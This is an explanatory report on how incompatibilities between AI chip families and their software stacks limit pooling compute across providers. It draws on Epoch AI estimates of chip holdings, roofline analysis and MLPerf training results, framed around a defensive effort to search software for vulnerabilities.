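# How differences between AI chips and their software limit the pooling of compute across providers

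## What chips must have in common to share work

AI compute is the capacity to carry out the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Most of it is in accelerators, chips built for matrix arithmetic: Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Each maker has its own programming tools, network links and number formats. Analysts nevertheless calculate the total nominal compute of a company, a country or the world by adding up the operations per second on the makers' specification sheets.

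Some arguments about AI safety rely on such totals. In Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak treats intelligence as roughly measurable in units of compute. He divides those units among attackers, defenders and neutral, profit-seeking users, and expects humanity to survive a hostile superintelligence as long as the defenders' share dominates the attackers'. He admits that this is somewhat oversimplified. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues more narrowly that the largest investors in compute will keep producing the strongest models, and could use them to counter the risks from weaker models that spread, if the balance between offence and defence allows it. If, as is often observed, legitimate companies and governments hold most accelerators, the defenders seem to start with a large advantage.

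Chips are much less interchangeable than that last step assumes, so a single defensive effort may be able to use only part of the nominal total compute.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for software flaws run at the AI company Anthropic with its language model Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers start an isolated container that holds a program and its source code, then ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, runs the program and writes a report. To keep many copies of the model busy, the researchers point each at a different file, starting with those the model has ranked most likely to hold bugs. A final copy checks whether each report is real and interesting. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000. A coalition that wanted to do the same for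 all widely used software within a few weeks might run thousands of copies on every accelerator it could borrow.

### From a line of code to the chip

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In PyTorch, a widely used framework for writing models, a programmer can write a matrix multiplication as `y = x @ w`, where x holds numbers that represent pieces of text (tokens) and w holds some of the model's learned weights. This line doesn't refer to a particular chip. PyTorch checks the shapes and number format of x and w, then looks up the routine for the device where they are stored.

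On an Nvidia GPU, the routine usually comes from Nvidia's cuBLAS library and launches a kernel, a small program that performs one operation. The kernel cuts the two matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's small, fast internal memory, feeds the tiles to the multiplying circuits and adds up the partial products. A compiler has already turned the kernel into machine instructions. The runtime library and the driver reserve memory and put the kernel in the chip's queue.

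AMD's software follows much the same steps under other names. TPUs rely more on their compiler, XLA, which takes in a whole computation, merges neighbouring operations and generates most of the machine code. Programmers write kernels by hand mainly where XLA's output is too slow. Amazon's Neuron compiler does a similar job for Trainium, and Huawei has its own tools, called CANN.

| Layer | Nvidia GPU | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | AMD GPU |
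|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch (Nvidia build), JAX | JAX, PyTorch through XLA | PyTorch or JAX with Neuron | PyTorch (AMD build), JAX |
| Compiler | nvcc | XLA | Neuron compiler | hipcc |
| Kernels | CUDA kernels, cuBLAS | XLA output, Pallas kernels | Neuron compiler output, NKI kernels | HIP kernels, rocBLAS |
| Communication library | NCCL | XLA collectives | Neuron collectives | RCCL |
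| Runtime and driver | CUDA | libtpu, TPU driver | Neuron | ROCm |

Together these layers form the software stack. The accelerators of one maker that run largely the same stack, across generations, form a chip family.

Nvidia and AMD chips are not interchangeable in practice, even though their columns look similar. *HetCCL* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that CUDA and HIP have different runtime interfaces, and that the machine code produced by nvcc or hipcc runs only on the matching hardware. Microsoft's MSCCL++ and Meta's TorchComms, two libraries for moving data among GPUs, support both makers, but each must be compiled for one or the other, so a single build cannot connect Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

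Porting a model, or making it run correctly and fast on a chip family it was not written for, involves many such routines. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes work on running one PyTorch program on several makers' chips, and the standard it uses to match operations across chips has more than 300 entries.

Even when ported code runs, it can give slightly different numbers. Tang and colleagues trace this to differences in how the makers lay out data and order additions. The order matters because chips round intermediate results. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 256 is 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding two ones to 256 one at a time therefore gives 256, but adding the ones together first gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a wider format, which greatly reduces these discrepancies but doesn't eliminate them.

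To test whether the differences mattered, Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four chips from unnamed makers. They compared the training loss (the model's error on its training text) with that on an Nvidia A100. The average gap ranged from 0.39% to 1.2%, within the 1.5% limit they had set. This is reassuring about gross errors, but 300 steps is a short part of a training run, and a similar loss is weak evidence that two versions of a finished model would find the same bugs.

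### Memory and number formats

An accelerator can only multiply numbers that its memory can hold and deliver in time. How much this matters depends on which phase of running a language model the chip is handling, prefill or decode. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt, such as a file of source code. It can handle many tokens at once, so it uses each weight many times after reading it from memory. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the weights.

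The two phases place very different demands on a chip. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so it can read all the weights at most 48 times a second. When decoding a single request, that limits it to 48 tokens a second, which takes about 7 trillion operations a second on a chip rated for nearly 2,000 trillion. Operators can use much of the remaining capacity by decoding many requests in the same pass, but each request needs some memory of its own, so memory size limits how many they can combine.

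Chips differ widely in memory capacity, and faster chips don't always have more of it. Tang and colleagues describe one chip with 96 gigabytes of memory that performs 182 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and another with 32 gigabytes that performs 512 trillion. A 70-gigabyte model fits on one of the slower chips with room to spare, but needs three of the faster ones with good links among them.

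Epoch AI tracks the world's stock of accelerators, and its *AI chips* now lists an index of inference performance (inference means running a finished model) that combines operations per second with memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through many steps on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year. Over the same period, 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times, so counting operations alone would have missed a large part of the change.

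Chips also differ in the number formats they support. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the memory the weights take up and, on most recent chips, doubles the rated speed. But there are several 8-bit formats, including INT8, which stores evenly spaced whole numbers, and FP8, which stores floating-point numbers that are close together near zero and farther apart elsewhere. FP8 itself varies between chips. On AMD's MI300X, the same eight bits represent half the value they do on an H100, so the software has to rescale to compensate. If a chip does not support FP8, engineers can convert the weights to INT8 and test the model again, or go back to 16 bits and accept the lower speed.

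### Links within a rack and between racks

Large models rarely fit on one chip, and frontier training runs never do, so chips have to exchange data. Inside a server or rack, they use short, fast links that each maker designs for its own chips: NVLink at Nvidia, Infinity Fabric at AMD, NeuronLink at Amazon, and Google's inter-chip interconnect, which extends well beyond a single rack. Each of the 72 GPUs in an Nvidia Blackwell rack can send about 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink. Between racks, data travels through network cards and switches, and a common 400-gigabit card carries 50 gigabytes a second. Chips from different families normally connect only through this slower network.

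The network is a smaller obstacle than the software that runs on top of it. In the basic method, one server copies data from its GPU into ordinary memory and sends it to another server, which copies it into its own GPU. Most large clusters instead use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card reads and writes the accelerator's memory directly. Kim and colleagues found that RDMA works between an Nvidia and an AMD GPU without changes to either driver, once each GPU's software has registered its memory with the card, and that the data needs no conversion. The obstacle is the communication library, which splits up the data, combines it and schedules the exchange. Nvidia's library, NCCL, and AMD's, RCCL, do not interoperate, so a standard PyTorch job cannot span the two makers' chips. Kim and colleagues wrote a layer that coordinates the two libraries. Their work covers only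 GPUs, so it provides little evidence about TPUs or Trainium.

### Three kinds of work

How much any of this matters depends on what the coalition wants to do.

Training a new model to find flaws would normally be a coupled job, meaning one computation whose chips must exchange results at every step. Engineers divide the job in several ways at once, and Tang and colleagues describe what the chips exchange in each case.

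- Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices among chips. Every block of the model then needs two rounds of combining results in the forward pass alone, which is why engineers keep it on the fastest links.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some consecutive layers, and a group passes on only its results at the boundary. Tang and colleagues use this method to connect different makers' chips.
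- Data parallelism gives each group a full copy of the model and a different part of the training data. After each step all groups combine their gradients, the corrections to the weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 16-bit gradients come to 200 gigabytes per copy, or four seconds of traffic for a single 400-gigabit card. Real clusters spread the load over many cards.

The chips in a coupled job thus need nearly everything in common: a communication library that spans them, adequate links, and arithmetic that agrees closely enough to keep the shared weights sound. They also need to finish their work at about the same time because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the slowest device holds up every collective exchange. If 50 chips split a job equally with 50 others that are twice as fast, the fast chips idle half the time, and the group delivers two-thirds of what its members could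 do separately. Giving the slow chips less work can recover much of this loss, provided they have enough memory for their part.

Using an existing model to search files for flaws requires chips to have far less in common. Carlini and colleagues used independent copies, which are many instances of one model that work on separate requests. Each copy had its own file, and no copy had to wait for another. A copy may spread over several chips, which makes it a small coupled job, but those chips can all belong to one family. A central queue sends out file names and collects reports, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. A chip that runs at half the speed gets through half as many files without delaying the others.

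Independent copies still need the same model to work correctly on every chip family involved, and small faults are more dangerous than they look. In the flaw search, each file goes to a different copy. If a faulty kernel on one family makes the model overlook bugs, the files those copies checked will seem clean. Equivalence testing is therefore needed to check that a model gives answers of the same quality on each family. A crash is easy to notice, but detecting that a search misses an additional fifth of the flaws requires testing it against known flaws.

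The coalition could also use different models for separate tasks, in which case the chips would need nothing in common. One company's model might look for flaws in browsers on TPUs while another's looks for flaws in operating systems on Nvidia GPUs. The companies would need to agree on little more than who covers what and how to write a report. Much of the defence that Barak proposes in the Windows on Theory essay could work this way. He wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times, and each company can monitor its own systems on its own hardware. Differences between chips would then have fairly little effect on his ratio of defenders to attackers. However, each part of the work would be only as good as the model assigned to it. If one model is far better than the rest at finding flaws, the coalition will want to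 use it everywhere, and will again need to run independent copies of it.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. ("Dense" excludes a faster mode that skips zeros.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 1.5 Trainium2 chips as one H100e. For chips without 8-bit support, it uses the 16-bit speed.

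Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent (H100e) an imperfect proxy because it rests on paper specifications. It counts INT8 and FP8 operations the same, although a model prepared for one format must be converted to use the other. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no public INT8 rating, so Epoch AI assumes it is about twice the 16-bit rating. The unit also does not account for memory. A Trainium2 has about as much memory as an H100 and two-thirds of the rated operations, so a given number of H100e in Trainium2 chips has roughly one and a half times the memory of the same number in H100s. The extra memory could help considerably in decode but hardly at all in prefill.

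### The usable share

The usable share is the part of nominal compute that one effort can put to work by a given day, after losses from differences between chips. For independent copies of one model it is, on day t:

U(t) = Σ s × a(t) × e

The sum runs over chip families, and each family has its own three values.

The first, s, is the family's share of nominal compute in H100e, calculated from estimates of chip sales. The shares of all families add up to one.

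a(t) is the fraction of the family's compute that has a working, tested version of the model by day t. It is zero if nobody has ported the model to the family, however many chips the family has. It can stay below one long after a successful port, because older generations may lack the memory or number format that the new version needs. Of the three values, only a(t) changes with the deadline. Engineers' time can raise it, but adding chips does not. The value is already high on the first day for a model that its owner serves on several families.

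The term e is the family's delivered speed per rated operation, relative to the H100. If a chip is rated at two H100e but does the work of only one H100, its e is 0.5. The H100's e is one by definition, and other chips can score higher, so U(t) can in principle exceed one. A chip's e also depends on the task. The same chip can have one e for reading source code in prefill and another for writing reports in decode, so a benchmark that measures only one of these doesn't establish the other.

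These values don't account for whether the owners would lend their chips, or whether the chips have power and are free of other work. U(t) is therefore the upper limit that the hardware and its software allow, and a real coalition would fall below it.

When separate systems run separate tasks, a(t) more loosely means the fraction of the family that runs any model good enough for its task. This fraction can be close to one from the start, but the result no longer measures the reach of a single model.

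For a coupled job, the total is the whole sum multiplied by a further factor, k, which accounts for coordination losses such as waiting for slow chips and sending traffic over slow links. k is the ratio of what the chip families deliver in one joint run to what they would deliver in total if each ran alone. Measuring it requires experiments on mixed clusters. Unlike the other values, k is specific to a particular combination of chips. Adding a family to a training run can reduce the total if the resulting drop in k loses more compute than the new chips add.

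## Chip counts: who holds which hardware

The usable share depends first on s, each chip family's share of nominal compute. Nobody publishes these shares directly, because chip makers rarely disclose how many chips they have sold and most buyers don't say how many they own. The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks accelerators from five makers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total, according to Epoch AI's quarterly data.

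### From revenue to chip counts

In its *Methodology* for chip sales, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from the revenue that Nvidia reports from computing hardware, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next three quarters. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the mix, and then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price to get the number of chips. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s, then Nvidia's newest chip, at roughly $43,000 each, for a total of $23.3 billion.

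Both the prices and the split among models are uncertain, so the researchers run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain value at random from a plausible range and calculates the number of chips. They report the median as the headline figure and the middle 90% of the results as the interval, which for those B300s runs from 461,000 to 638,000. For most intervals in the database, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

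TPUs are harder to count because Google was their only direct buyer until 2026. Epoch AI's researchers work from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, and have to make assumptions about Broadcom's profit margin and the mix of TPU generations. Their *Changelog* reports that in January 2026 they revised the mix on expert advice, assuming that Google had moved to new generations sooner. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% but their estimated compute by 36%.

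The intervals around chip estimates cover only the uncertainty included in the model. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed volumes and the earlier figure relied on inferences from one large building project. The correction removed about 0.74 million H100e, slightly more than the estimate for all of Huawei's chips. The Huawei estimate may be no more reliable, since it isn't based on a revenue model and Epoch AI warns readers not to take its intervals too literally.

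### Shares by maker and generation

The totals below sum Epoch AI's quarterly medians from the start of 2022. Each total is the number of chips multiplied by the H100e per chip, using an average H100e where a row combines several models. The quarterly data predate the Trainium2 correction, so the Amazon row uses the lower figure. In that row, 1.4 million chips at 0.674 H100e each make 0.944 million H100e, and older Amazon chips add 0.192 million.

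| Chips | Sold (millions) | H100e per chip | Total H100e (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 2% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.31 | 1.00 | 4.31 | 25% |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.60 | 2.53 | 4.05 | 23% |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.94 | 2.53 | 2.37 | 14% |
| Nvidia export versions (A800, H800, H20) | 1.73 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 2% |
| **All Nvidia** | 9.47 | 1.20 | 11.38 | 66% |
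| **Google TPU** | 5.66 | 0.55 | 3.10 | 18% |
| **Amazon Trainium and Inferentia** | 2.40 | 0.47 | 1.14 | 7% |
| **AMD Instinct** | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 6% |
| **Huawei Ascend** | 1.25 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 4% |
| **Total** | 19.58 | 0.89 | 17.34 | 100% |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The total is below 20 million because the data stop before the end of 2025: at the end of September for AMD, in late October for Nvidia and in early November for TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia at over 13 million H100e and Google's TPUs at about 3.7 million by the end of 2025. Substituting those two figures brings the total to 19.6 million and hardly changes the shares, with Nvidia still at 66% and TPUs at 19%.

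A model that runs only on Nvidia chips can use at most about two-thirds of nominal compute. Porting it to TPUs as well would raise that share to 84%, adding Amazon's chips would bring it to 90%, and adding AMD's would bring it to 96%. A coalition short of engineers should probably start with TPUs, unless its members hold other chips.

Two generations make up nearly all of Nvidia's compute: Hopper (the H100 and H200) accounts for 38% and Blackwell (the B200 and B300) for 56%. The 900,000 A100s counted make up under 2% of the world's total compute. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, so its total may overstate the compute in use, but even if owners had scrapped every A100, the total would fall by only 0.28 million H100e.

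The export versions, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers under US export rules, are a more extreme case. They make up 18% of the Nvidia chips in the table but only 3% of Nvidia's compute. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million of one model, the H20.

The database leaves out smaller makers, including Meta and Microsoft, whose own accelerators Epoch AI believes are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. Its data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. These gaps make Nvidia's share look slightly too large. Counting by rated speed probably introduces a bigger error, at least for work other than training. Epoch AI considers the conversion to H100e most accurate for training.

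### Who owns the chips

A coalition borrows chips from owners, who may each hold several chip families. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Ascend chips to Chinese customers. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's statement to investors that its largest cloud customers account for around half of its data-centre revenue with financial analysts' estimates of how much each of them buys. It derives 2025 shares of about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle. It then adds 3–6% to their chip counts because big customers pay less per chip.

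Some of these estimates rest on judgement. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11%, mostly using 2024 data. At that share, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, even though Meta was investing heavily in AI. The researchers found this implausible and raised the estimate. They are less sure about Oracle, which few analysts cover.

Ownership is very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US data centre operators (often called hyperscalers), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has around 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of that is in TPUs, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. CoreWeave, the largest of the cloud companies that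 specialise in renting out GPUs, has about 0.85 million, and Elon Musk's xAI has about 0.55 million. Roughly a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't list individually, including dozens of smaller cloud companies and projects backed by national governments.

Nvidia's chips, at 13 million H100e, are by far the largest block of compute that shares a software stack, but no single company controls much of it. If Microsoft's 21% share of revenue applied to the whole block, Microsoft would hold about 2.7 million H100e. Google's TPUs are therefore probably the largest block of a single chip family under one owner. An agreement with Google could make 19% of nominal compute available to a model that runs on TPUs. To get as much from Nvidia chips, the coalition would need agreements with at least two of the biggest owners.

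Most of the big owners have mixed fleets:

- Google has about 1.2 million H100e in Nvidia chips besides its TPUs.
- Meta has about 1.8 million in Nvidia chips and 0.46 million in AMD chips.
- Amazon has more Nvidia compute than Trainium compute.
- Microsoft relies mainly on Nvidia, but it and Meta have bought most of AMD's accelerators.

An Nvidia-only model could thus run on 80% of Meta's compute but only 25% of Google's.

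A coalition of all five companies would have a more varied mix of chips than the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the five own around 60% of the world's Nvidia compute, or 7.8 million of 13 million H100e. They hold about 14.2 million H100e in total (71% of the world's 20 million), so Nvidia chips make up about 55% of their compute, compared with 66% worldwide. TPUs make up 26%, compared with 19% worldwide. The companies with the most compute to lend have also designed their own chips, so a coalition that used only Nvidia hardware would leave out a larger share of its compute than the world totals suggest.

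China's share is less certain. Epoch AI puts it at just over 5% at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source by rated speed. That estimate leaves out chips smuggled in despite US export controls, which Epoch AI separately puts at 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. Counting them as Chinese would raise the share to between 6.5% and 13%. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to track where chips had ended up since 2022, and found about 10% in China and 72% in the United States. This result fits the higher range better, although it shows where chips are located rather than who owns them, and American companies also build data centres abroad.

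A coalition without Chinese members would have a simpler software problem. There is little evidence that Huawei sells many Ascend chips outside China, so the coalition could ignore them, and the other four chip families would cover practically everything it could borrow.

### Sold and installed chips

Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker records the sale, often before anyone has put it in a data centre. The first buyer may be a company that assembles servers. The final owner then needs a building, power and network equipment, and installation can take weeks or months.

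Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips took one quarter to come into operation, and 12 million if they took two. The evidence on actual delays is patchy. In May 2025, CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and first revenue, and by the end of the year it reported a few weeks. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of the compute Google owned was operational, with an interval of 55% to 88%, and 74% of the compute Meta owned.

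The delay affects new chips most. About 77% of the B300 compute in the table dates from after June 2025, so with a two-quarter delay most of it would not yet have been installed at the end of the year. The fleet that an emergency effort could have used in December 2025 was older than the sales figures suggest, with a larger share of Hopper chips and a smaller share of Blackwell chips. The same applies to Google's newest TPU, the TPUv7, which Google only began to receive in the third quarter.

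### Who uses them

AI developers often rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs share their parent companies' fleets with advertising, search and other businesses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column of the table lists the main chips in the fleets these developers use.

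| Developer | H100e (millions) | 90% interval | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | TPU, Nvidia |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Trainium2, Nvidia, TPU |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Nvidia, AMD |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Nvidia |

Together they had about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the chips in operation if the installation delay was one quarter and about half if it was two. The companies with the strongest models probably could not have used most of the world's accelerators through their own allocations alone. They would have had to ask cloud companies to displace other customers, or their parent companies to interrupt profitable work such as choosing which ads to show.

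The estimate for OpenAI is the most solid of the larger ones. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI used Nvidia chips in roughly the proportions Nvidia sold them, and divides the total power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100e. The two results agree, which is reassuring because the methods use largely separate evidence.

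Google DeepMind's figure involves more guesswork. The calculation counts 69% of Google's 4.98 million H100e as operational, or 3.42 million. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research use 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall, which gives 1.58 million. Nobody outside Google can check the two percentages, so the interval is wide. A coalition that dealt with Google rather than DeepMind might obtain a little over twice as much compute.

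Anthropic has the most fragmented fleet of the five. The estimate of its total capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors, and may well be biased. Epoch AI looked at Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, and concluded that Trainium2 used about 52% of that capacity. Trainium2 chips provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for a mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs. In the median case, 716 megawatts of Trainium2 provide about 0.54 million H100e, and the other 661 megawatts provide about 0.65 million.

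With a model that ran only on Nvidia chips, Anthropic could not have used much more than half of its compute, and probably less, since some of the 0.65 million is in TPUs. OpenAI could have used nearly all of its compute with such a model. In a pooled effort, however, the disadvantage could reverse. A developer whose model already runs on Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium can, in principle, use chip families that make up about 90% of nominal compute, while a developer whose model runs only on Nvidia chips is limited to 66% until it ports its model.

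### Changes during 2026

All these shares describe the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI expected spending plans to support two- to threefold growth in the total stock during 2026. That would bring the stock to 40 to 60 million H100e by year-end, at least half of it less than a year old.

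The supply of TPUs has grown especially fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined compute of 2 million H100e, twice that of the previous quarter. Shipments over the two quarters total about 3 million H100e, or 80% of the TPU compute that Google had at the end of 2025. This may have reduced Nvidia's share, depending on how much Nvidia sold in the same months. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

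The simple link between chip families and owners is also weakening. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic, along with chips that OpenAI and Meta designed for themselves. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, which makes its fleet larger but no more uniform. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the first OpenAI chips have shipped. OpenAI's compute came almost entirely from Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, and its engineers now have a second software stack to support.

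## Benchmarks: rated speed and delivered speed

Adding up H100-equivalents assumes that every chip does the same amount of work per rated operation. But all chips fall short of their ratings, some by much more than others. The term e in the formula for the usable share corrects for this. Part of e can be calculated from the makers' specification sheets. The rest depends mostly on software and can only be determined by measurement.

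### The roofline rule

An accelerator has to read numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and the slower of the two activities sets its pace. Engineers call this the roofline rule, after the shape of its graph:

speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's rated operations per second, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads.

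Each second, an H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion FP8 operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory, so it must perform about 591 operations per byte to reach its rated speed. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and each token uses it for two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The H100 can therefore reach its rated speed only if it processes about 295 tokens each time it reads the weights.

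Prefill is well above that threshold. A source file of 5,000 tokens allows about 10,000 operations per byte, so P sets the speed and H100e is a reasonable measure. In decode, each request adds only one token per pass. With 32 requests in a batch, I is 64, and the H100 cannot exceed 214 trillion operations a second, or 11% of its rating. Larger batches help, but the chip must also read each request's stored context (the KV cache), and requests with different contexts can't share those reads. When contexts are long, these reads take up most of the bandwidth, and adding requests no longer helps much.

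In small-batch decode, a chip's worth relative to an H100 is therefore its bandwidth divided by the H100's. Dividing that ratio by the chip's H100e gives e. The table shows the results using the makers' specifications, with 8-bit weights on every chip. The Ascend 910C's H100e is based on an assumed 8-bit rating.

| Chip | H100e | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth relative to H100 | e in small-batch decode |
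|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.19 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 4.8 | 1.43 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200, B300 | 2.53 | 8.0 | 2.39 | 0.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.33 | 7.4 | 2.20 | 0.9 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 2.9 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 5.3 | 1.58 | 1.2 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.54 | 8.0 | 2.39 | 0.9 |
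| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 1.2 |

The newest chips from Nvidia, Google and AMD all come out at 0.9, so an H100e from any of them is worth about the same on paper. Older chips and export versions differ much more. The TPU v6e looks poor in decode, which matters because Google still had many older TPUs at the end of 2025.

### Two chips that the count misjudges

The A100 has no FP8 circuits. Nvidia rates it at 624 trillion INT8 operations a second, or 0.32 H100e, but at only 312 trillion in 16-bit formats. If the H100s run a model in FP8 and the A100s have to run it in 16 bits, an A100 does prefill at 0.16 times the speed of an H100. This is half its rated 0.32, so its e is 0.5.

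The same A100 does better in decode, where it runs at 0.30 of an H100's speed, close to the A100's nominal value. It reads 2.04 terabytes a second, or 1.02 trillion 16-bit weights, while the H100 reads 3.35 trillion 8-bit weights. Storing the A100's weights as 8-bit integers and expanding them to 16 bits just before multiplying would raise it to 0.61 of an H100 in decode but leave prefill at 0.16.

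The H20, by contrast, has its arithmetic speed cut to 296 trillion FP8 operations a second, but Nvidia gave it more memory bandwidth than the H100. It is rated at 0.15 H100e and delivers about that in prefill, but in small-batch decode it performs like 1.19 H100s, eight times its rating.

The H20's advantage shrinks as batches grow, because it reaches its rated speed at only 37 tokens per pass. If reading the weights is the only memory traffic, an H20 runs at 0.69 times the speed of an H100 at a batch of 64, 0.35 times at 128, and back to 0.15 times near 300. Long contexts slow this decline because they keep both chips limited by memory bandwidth.

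The 1.5 million H20s total only 0.22 million H100 equivalents (H100e), but in small-batch decode they could match up to 1.8 million H100s. A coalition without Chinese members would probably have access to few of them.

Blackwell GPUs gain from supporting a newer format, much as A100s lose from lacking one, but the 8-bit count leaves out this gain. According to Nvidia, Blackwell performs 4-bit (FP4) calculations at twice its FP8 rate, and Blackwell Ultra, the generation of the B300, at three times its FP8 rate. If a model keeps its quality at 4 bits, e could rise to 2 or 3 in prefill and to about 1.9 in decode.

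### Training results

The best-known tests of delivered speed are the MLPerf benchmarks, which the engineering consortium MLCommons runs. The training tests measure how many minutes a system takes to train a model to a set quality. In the closed division, every entrant must train the same reference model. The June 2026 round, v6.0, included 95 systems using 13 kinds of accelerator, according to MLCommons (2026).

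The next round, v6.1 in November 2026, allows an unusually direct comparison between makers because Google and Nvidia both trained DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Google published its fastest time on Ironwood, its name for the TPUv7, and the Chinese technology news site IT之家 lists the times on smaller TPU clusters in *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. Nvidia (2026) reports on GB300 systems, which use B300 GPUs, and on its new Rubin GPUs. The cloud company CoreWeave reports that 256 Rubin GPUs ran the test 2.7 times as fast as 256 GPUs in its older GB200 systems, which implies about 47.7 minutes for the GB200s.

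The last column multiplies the number of chips by their H100e and the minutes they took. A lower number means more work per H100e.

| Chip | Number | Reported by | Minutes | H100e-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 256 | CoreWeave | 47.7 | 30,900 |
| GB300 | 256 | Google | 31.96 | 20,700 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | Nvidia | 8.03 | 20,800 |
| GB300 | 10,240 | IT之家 | 1.38 | 35,800 |
| TPUv7 | 2,048 | IT之家 | 5.03 | 24,000 |
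| TPUv7 | 4,096 | IT之家 | 2.62 | 25,000 |
| TPUv7 | 8,192 | Google | 1.70 | 32,400 |
| Rubin | 1,024 | Nvidia | 4.14 | 37,500 |

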